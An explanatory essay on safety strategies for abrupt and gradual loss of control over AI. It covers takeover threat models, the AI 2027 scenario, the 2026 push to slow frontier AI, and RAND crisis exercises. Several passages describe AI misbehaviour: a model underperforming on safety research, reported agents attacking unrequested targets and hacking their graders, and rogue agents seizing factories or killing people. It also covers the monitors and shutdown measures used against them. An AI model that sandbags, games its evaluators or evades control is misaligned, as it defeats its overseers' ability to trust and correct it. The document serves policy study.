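# Safety strategies for abrupt and for gradual loss of control over AI

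## Two pictures of how control over AI could be lost

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop AI systems. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some expect abrupt loss, within hours to months, through a few identifiable events or decisions. Others expect gradual loss, over years, through many small handovers of work and judgement to machines, none of them decisive. The disagreement matters in practice because a precaution that works against one kind of loss may do little against the other.

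An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Training is the process in which computers set those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly while processing enormous amounts of text and other data. For the largest models, this occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running a model means using the finished numbers to do work, and a company can run many copies of one trained model at once, in many buildings, for millions of users. Engineers call both training and running models workloads, and both use computing power, or "compute", which is the capacity of chips to perform calculations. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Delegation means letting an AI system take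 decisions or do work that people did before.

Official definitions of loss of control vary in breadth. The first edition of an international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), counted only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) noted that this wording left out cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), includes them. The European Union set a lower bar in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down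 a model". A product already on sale could plausibly meet that test. The lower bar suits the study of gradual loss, in which people might spend years still able to take back control, though doing so would keep getting harder and more costly.

### Abrupt loss

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" from an "accumulative" hypothesis about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system (one that surpasses human abilities) causes such a catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Kasirzadeh treats this as the conventional view and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be one decisive moment in history.

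Another philosopher, Bales (2024), lays out the reasoning behind it in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. AI progress has been fast and might accelerate, since AI tools help engineers build better AI and profits fund more research. AI systems could then outperform people in many fields and also outnumber them, while companies and armies build them into markets and weapons. At that point they could seize further power if they tried and managed to coordinate. Some systems will pursue goals, either because designers want that or because training happens to produce it. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and more of them usually helps more, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, a tendency philosophers call instrumental convergence. Finally, nobody has solved the technical problem of giving a system goals that reliably include respect for human welfare.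 If the orthogonality thesis is correct, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so intelligence alone would not supply such goals.

The standard story of losing control over AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An engineer gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system reasons that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain usable material, so it eliminates them. In Kasirzadeh's account of how this would spread, the system first gains control of computing resources, which makes it more capable and lets it reach further into factories, energy grids and finance. Each gain also leaves outsiders less chance to intervene. Natural systems have limits on growth, as when predators run out of prey and starve, but nothing in this story limits the AI system in that way.

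Bales does not endorse the whole argument. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and he expects people to act against the danger. He also distinguishes three outcomes that discussions of takeover tend to treat as one: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, might deprive them of the means to build a good life, or might take away humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. The most radical of these require extremely powerful AI systems, and Bales calls the case for expecting such systems speculative.

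In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the governance researcher Chin (2025) criticizes people who argue for sudden loss of control because they seldom spell out the physical steps. They argue instead that catastrophe is the default once a superintelligence exists. He compares sudden loss to the 1973 coup in Chile. In March of that year, President Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent, from 36 percent in 1970. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, ended 46 years of democratic rule and began a dictatorship that lasted 17 years. The parallel holds for speed, secrecy and the difficulty of reversal. It is weaker on means, since the Chilean army already had weapons and a chain of command, and an AI system would first have to acquire something equivalent or receive it from people.

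### Gradual loss

For Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, no AI system needs to seek power at all. They make six claims:

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two forces keep these systems in line. People steer them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. People also steer them implicitly, because the systems cannot function without human labour and thought.
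3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both forces weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that harm people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company with economic power can lobby for rules that bring it more.
6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to feed and house themselves.

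The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen implicit steering disappear. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee. Customers can reliably buy one because many people earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing coffee, and the customers have money because they do useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI systems do the work, money by default stops flowing mainly to workers, and the main incentive to produce what workers want disappears.

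Culture has a comparable safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread on their own does not have this limit. States also need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some soldiers and officials can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as evidence that governments listen to their people less when they need their taxes less.

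Their examples combine into a story. Firms in a rich country replace most of their staff with AI systems because competitors that do so can charge less. The government taxes the AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Growth is high, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue and ministers still sign the laws, but AI systems draft them and advise on what the existing law means. Citizens now depend on the state for their income, but the state no longer needs their work. When some of them object to a policy, automated policing systems predict the protest. No one in the story can say when people lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end point, in which people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence. The loss of control becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring that influence.

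People may not notice and stop this process, partly because early signs can be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model, drawing on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines can do every task. Competition also penalises any firm or country that holds back alone. Remedies can solve one problem and create another. The citizens' income in the story repairs the economic damage but gives the state leverage over everyone who receives it.

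The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that human participation keeps institutions responsive. Rentier states support this, though not uniformly. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. The second is that AI will keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share, openly or tacitly. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed people for much of their work, the third claim would hold only in part and people would keep some of their leverage.

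### Active and passive loss

Bengio's review instead classifies loss of control by what the AI systems do. In active loss of control, they behave in ways that undermine human control. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that leave people with little incentive to oversee them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers have focused mostly on active loss of control that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only active loss, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

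Abrupt loss of control is usually active and gradual loss usually passive, but there are exceptions. Active loss would be gradual if a system concealed its aims for years while people gave it more and more responsibility. Passive loss can be abrupt, as when automated trading programs with no aims beyond their instructions bring down a market in minutes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. When choosing precautions, the speed of the loss matters more than whether it is active or passive, because speed determines how many chances people get to respond.

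### Why the pictures favour different precautions

An abrupt loss of control leaves few moments to act, such as when a company decides whether to continue a training run, when someone gives a new model access to outside networks, or when a security team has a few hours to respond to the first strange behaviour. Each carries a large share of the total risk, so it is worth putting great effort into persuading the few executives and officials who will make the decisions. It is also worth preparing crisis options, which are actions planned in advance for quick use in an emergency. The simplest is a halt, which stops the training or running of an AI system.

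Gradual loss of control offers many moments to intervene, but none of them looks urgent. Suppose a government agency hands 2 percent of its remaining decisions to AI systems every month. After three years it has handed over slightly more than half, yet no month looked much different from the one before. Each handover also has a good local reason, such as a shorter queue or a lower bill. People judging case by case will therefore approve nearly all of them, and no single event will call for an emergency team. Three precautions suit this pattern better: continuous measurement, limits on delegation, and precommitted thresholds, which are measured levels, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. With a threshold, people don't have to decide whether to act at a moment when the next small step looks harmless.

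Chin draws a similar division based on where precautions can work. For sudden loss, he places them mainly upstream, in development, where companies should halt work on models that approach dangerous levels of automated research. For gradual loss, he finds upstream action difficult because the hazard is a generally capable AI system, which most people want, so precautions have to come downstream, where society absorbs the technology. The economics of AI fit this division. Frontier training takes place in a few companies and a limited number of sites, so it is clear where a halt would apply, while running a model is spread across millions of users, few of whom do anything alarming.

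Kasirzadeh argues that the two kinds of risk call for different institutions. Decisive risks call for central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced development and a coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. A central unsolved problem for this second design is where to set thresholds, and any threshold set today would be partly a guess. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which people's influence is critically compromised among their open research questions, and Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to other work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that small decreases in control may go undetected until people have already ceded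 authority.

### When slow erosion ends in a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis involves both gradual and abrupt change. Small disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated media have made public debate close to impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, riots follow, and governments that might once have organised a joint response are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to do so. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

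One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her point about how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most countries recovered economically from the pandemic.

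A smaller case occurred on 6 May 2010, when the leading US stock indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour. The Flash Crash, as it became known, briefly erased almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators traced the fall to one very large sell order and the selling by high-speed trading algorithms that followed it. Chin stresses that the market fell in minutes but the move to automated trading had taken years. Because prices recovered so quickly, the episode illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how bad its consequences could be.

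Barrett and colleagues use the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to explain why the slow phase goes unnoticed. Organisations grow complacent when nothing fails, and operators keep an outdated idea of how their system behaves. Weaknesses pile up until some event exposes several at once. Investigators then tend to concentrate on the event when they should ask how the controls decayed. Regular audits, and formal checks whenever someone changes the system, can pick up weak signals before such an event.

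The argument for abrupt loss of control also includes a slow phase. In Bales's account, AI systems can seize power partly because people have already given them a great deal of it, in the military and the economy. For example, a sudden takeover in 2035 might depend on ten years of ordinary procurement decisions.

Planners cannot simply choose between the two pictures, because delegation to AI during the slow years determines whether emergency measures will work in a crisis. If hospitals, payment systems and power grids come to rely on AI systems, a halt that would have caused little disruption in one year may be intolerable five years later, even though the legal power to order it has not changed. Measurement can show that dependence is growing, but it cannot stop a cyberattack when it happens. Kasirzadeh proposes a tiered framework that combines distributed monitoring with central oversight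 of advanced AI development, but does not work out how to divide money and authority between the two. Planners cannot settle the division by calculating odds either, because expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, a condition that planning researchers call deep uncertainty.

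## Persuading the people who decide: the 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI

Persuasion suits the abrupt scenario because so few people would make the decisions that matter. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which a single committee vote determines whether humanity survives.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its researchers then notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately underperforming. Probes, tools for reading a model's internal activity, also keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover.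 Neither finding is conclusive, and probes can give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, extends its contract with OpenBrain and creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be working against its makers and that the whole project depends on it. Their colleagues answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or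 negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and monitoring.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess because of public pressure and its members' own fears. Two members switching sides would have reversed the result. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies until they contradict one another. That gives the company enough evidence to switch Agent-4 off. Its replacement speeds up research about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but people can follow its reasoning. In the other ending, OpenBrain races on and an AI system kills everyone with a biological weapon.

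The vote is fictional and does not forecast how a real committee would behave. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for a way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend the rest of the slowdown ending, in which the eventual superintelligence obeys senior company and government officials, giving a very small group power over everyone else.

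The story is more useful as an account of how persuasion might work. The safety team's arguments fail when only the company's leaders hear them, but succeed after a leak, a public outcry and the arrival of outsiders. The vote can settle the matter because OpenBrain is so far ahead of its American competitors. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, later dropped that assumption. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each one month behind. A committee that slowed OpenBrain would then have slowed only one of three companies.

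By July 2026 Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario, and his co-authors were calling for a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### The employees' letter

Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. They included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The signers asked for the means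 to slow down in case society needed them, but did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted.

The letter appeared soon after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the incident caused widespread alarm inside the companies. Experts told the magazine that no single company could credibly slow down alone. The companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at the same time, with a way to verify compliance.

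Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' situation in terms of a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose each of two companies values racing while the other slows at 4 points, both slowing at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 1. Each company scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed.

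Now suppose somebody convinces both companies that any racing, by either of them, creates a danger that lowers each one's payoff by 2 points. If both race, each gets 0. A company that slows alone gets −1, since its rival's racing still endangers it, so it is better off racing too. But if its rival slows, a company now gets 3 for slowing and only 2 for racing. Each company will therefore slow if it is confident that the other will, but persuading them of the danger doesn't give them that confidence. It has to come from somewhere else, such as inspections or a law that covers both.

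Schulman wrote that he had signed the public letter because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it. He also wanted the companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

By December 2026, the government's closest step in that direction was an arrangement with China for a hotline to report AI incidents, which the White House announced in September. A hotline may help the two governments through an emergency, but it cannot measure how fast anyone is developing AI and does not require either government to slow down. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the decision.

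### Amodei's essay and the evaluator pledges

In September several people with the formal power to slow their own companies publicly asked others to make them do it. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

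The most detailed proposal was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

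He wrote that he had thought little of the 2023 calls for a pause because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers was, he wrote, like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the faults that researchers need to study, so he now thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. The claim is plausible, but it depends on companies spending those years on safety research.

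Amodei addressed other companies and governments, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
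3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. It could also supply the confidence missing from the two-company example, since a company could learn from people other than its rival whether the rival was keeping its word. The evaluators' role, as Amodei described it, did not include stopping a training run.

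Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the danger in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain used Agent-4 internally and the public first heard of it from a newspaper. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to Stephanie Chan, who signed the employees' letter.

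Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. It also described the financial pressures on the people making these statements. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible public share sale, and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and AI development. The two-company example shows why a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while it raises money to go faster.

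Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had outside evaluators at work by November. Of the pledges the executives made in September, this one was the furthest along. It remained voluntary, so Anthropic could end it. Some companies also voluntarily paused parts of their work in 2026.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reported that the summit followed suggestions from technology leaders to slow frontier development or risk losing control.

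The companies promised four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether the models hack into systems. An internal team, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator, will check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop more capable models, although the executives had asked for ways to slow down.

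The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might eventually make sense, but the accord created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also signed two executive orders that day, which bind federal agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the other concerned a government website.

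The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that broke its voluntary commitments, because the companies made them in public. The agency could use this power against a company that never hired an auditor, but not against one that develops models too fast, because no company promised to go slower.

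The auditors are another weak point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the companies agreed on no common auditor or testing method. The Cato Institute counts this as a strength, since each company can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. But her question is fair, because a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid the strict ones.

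On 3 December officials met the companies again and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. The dates make it possible to tell whether a company is late, which was not possible in September, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

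### The argument that rivals would not stop

Trump opposes tighter rules partly for the sake of economic growth and partly because of competition with China. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name* summarised his view that excessive restrictions could weaken the American position in that competition. Others have long believed that a pause would give China the advantage, and Amodei shares much of this concern. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wants to keep China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Persuading China to cooperate may be harder while the United States holds back chips that Chinese companies need.

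Even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* supports this view. OpenBrain slows down and loses its lead within about two months. The President then uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. A real president might be unable or unwilling to do this, and without it the slowdown would have left DeepCent level with OpenBrain or ahead.

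The argument is much stronger against a pause by one country than against an agreement between two, because it assumes that China would refuse to slow down under any terms. In the story, China wants a mutual slowdown because it has less computing power and expects to lose the race, but its early approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. China's reaction is invented, but the reasoning behind it is familiar, since the side that is behind has the most to gain from a freeze.

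Verification is the harder problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe three ways to verify a slowdown. Intelligence agencies could look for large training runs, though a country might hide one. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is simple and reliable but extremely expensive. Devices built into the chips could report what the chips are computing, if engineers can protect the devices from tampering. Even the strictest option would miss some hidden sites. A site with 5 percent of a country's former computing power could do research at roughly 5 percent of the former speed, which is tolerable for a few months. Over several years, the side that cheated better would gain the advantage. A verified slowdown is therefore more realistic as a way to gain time than as a permanent arrangement.

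### Whether agreement would last

People who have been persuaded can change their minds or leave their jobs. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their release. By the end of September, Crowell & Moring observed, his White House had apparently reversed direction and endorsed self-policing. The accord will not bind his successor, and the Cato Institute, which broadly welcomes it, questions how long voluntary rules of this kind can govern AI.

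Executives face a similar difficulty. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders cannot hold the company to that, because the condition depends on what it believes. In the same essay he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. A law would bind companies whose leaders disagree with him and would outlast his time in charge. Congress also had two bills before it that would let officials order an emergency shutdown of AI systems.

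A crisis can help persuasion or undo it. The Hugging Face incident moved people whom years of argument had not, including Amodei. But alarm fades, and people deciding in an emergency will be tired, short of information and afraid of losing to a rival. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, for example, government and company officials agree months before the vote on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where someone detects "anything suspicious". When the findings about Agent-4 arrive, the committee argues about whether they are good enough, and four of its ten members vote against slowing down at all.

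## RAND's exercises with officials in a simulated AI crisis

Real officials have taken part in exercises resembling the fictional committee that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe. Since 2025 RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has run two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players must advise the US president during an AI crisis. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, although researchers disagree about the definition. An earlier RAND study, *Strategic Information Warfare*, used the same format to take senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through an imaginary crisis.

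RAND's researchers think the effects of AGI are too large and uncertain for the US government to handle mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to change through particular crises, so they want to know beforehand which decisions will come up and what people will need to make them. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, described their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios.

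### Four sessions of Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario that comes closest to abrupt loss of control. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time and 50 in all. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and nine junior analysts among its twelve players. Smith and colleagues report in how many sessions players raised an issue, but not whether officials chose differently from analysts.

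Players needed no preparation. They acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed them and answered questions, and fictional staff gave them options. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology and world politics had barely changed.

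In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players still had to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

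### How not knowing the attacker shaped the choices

In the first turn, players' preferred response depended mostly on who or what was responsible. If China had launched the attack, players saw it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had got out of control, they thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it spreading. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help, and a wrong guess about who was responsible could mean threatening an indispensable partner or trusting the attacker.

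Players in all four sessions worried about further attacks while they waited for better evidence, and said that this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if the action itself caused disruption. They also identified some "no-regret" responses that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have penetrated, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

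Players in another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, also had to act without knowing who was behind an attack. They learned that China had built an AI system that was closing the security holes American intelligence relied on, and then saw a wave of cyberattacks on American industry and Taiwan. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of the six sessions, the evidence pointed to Beijing but was inconclusive, and an AI system beyond its operators' control might have been responsible. Many players still argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access before it disappeared. Doubt about the attacker did not reliably make players cautious, because the fear of permanently losing an option could outweigh it.

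Beliefs about time had a similar effect in a third scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year and an American company claims to have built it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who expected a decisive advantage for whoever built AGI first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. People who hope to persuade officials before a crisis may do better to address these beliefs than to seek support for a particular emergency measure, because the choice of measure follows from them.

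The ten Viral Uplift exercises, with 119 participants, partly support this. They concerned an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to make similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, again found that recommendations depended on a few judgements. An important disagreement here, though, was whether to restrict AI models or to target the particular people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

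### What the players found missing

Players in all four Robot Insurgency sessions wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, and doubted that the government could do it. Switching off everything would do great harm, so they wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems. But they didn't know which systems those were, where they were in use, or how to reach the companies that owned them, some of which would be abroad. A compromised machine might also ignore a command sent over the network, so some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. In two sessions, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

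Players also wanted a way to study an AI system quickly, to find out whose it was and whether the attack was an accident. Private companies have much of the expertise, so several players thought the government would need a standing arrangement with AI developers. For the second turn, players asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China on rogue AI. The incident hotline that the White House announced in September 2026 would partly meet the last request. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks as well, so officials would need another way to communicate.

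No player had a good way to deal with the agents themselves. Suggestions for a counterattack ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. Some players thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible. Some wanted to ask civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, but others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed this agreed only that the government would need to have its public messages ready.

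*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. No one had agreed beforehand when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, so the officials spent time arguing about what they were facing that they could have spent responding. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single company.

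The European officials asked for thresholds agreed in advance, which seem better suited to gradual loss of control. Thresholds also save time in a crisis, because officials have already debated how serious a situation must be to warrant action.

### Who should prepare what

A year earlier, RAND researchers had divided up much of this work in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The paper deals with cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It sorts its recommendations into detection, escalation (deciding who must know and act) and containment, and names who should carry out each one. It assigns some of the work to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models.

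| Stage | AI developers | Governments | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Improve and standardise tests for dangerous abilities, together with researchers | Improve information sharing, including the tracking of computing resources | Agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it |
| Escalation | Write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly | Consider compulsory reporting of risks and incidents; protect whistleblowers and give them a channel | Coordinate across industries and countries, with the safety institutes |
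| Containment | Prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible | Strengthen security around the numbers that make up a trained model, and around training techniques | Research containment and alignment; build a stronger safety culture |

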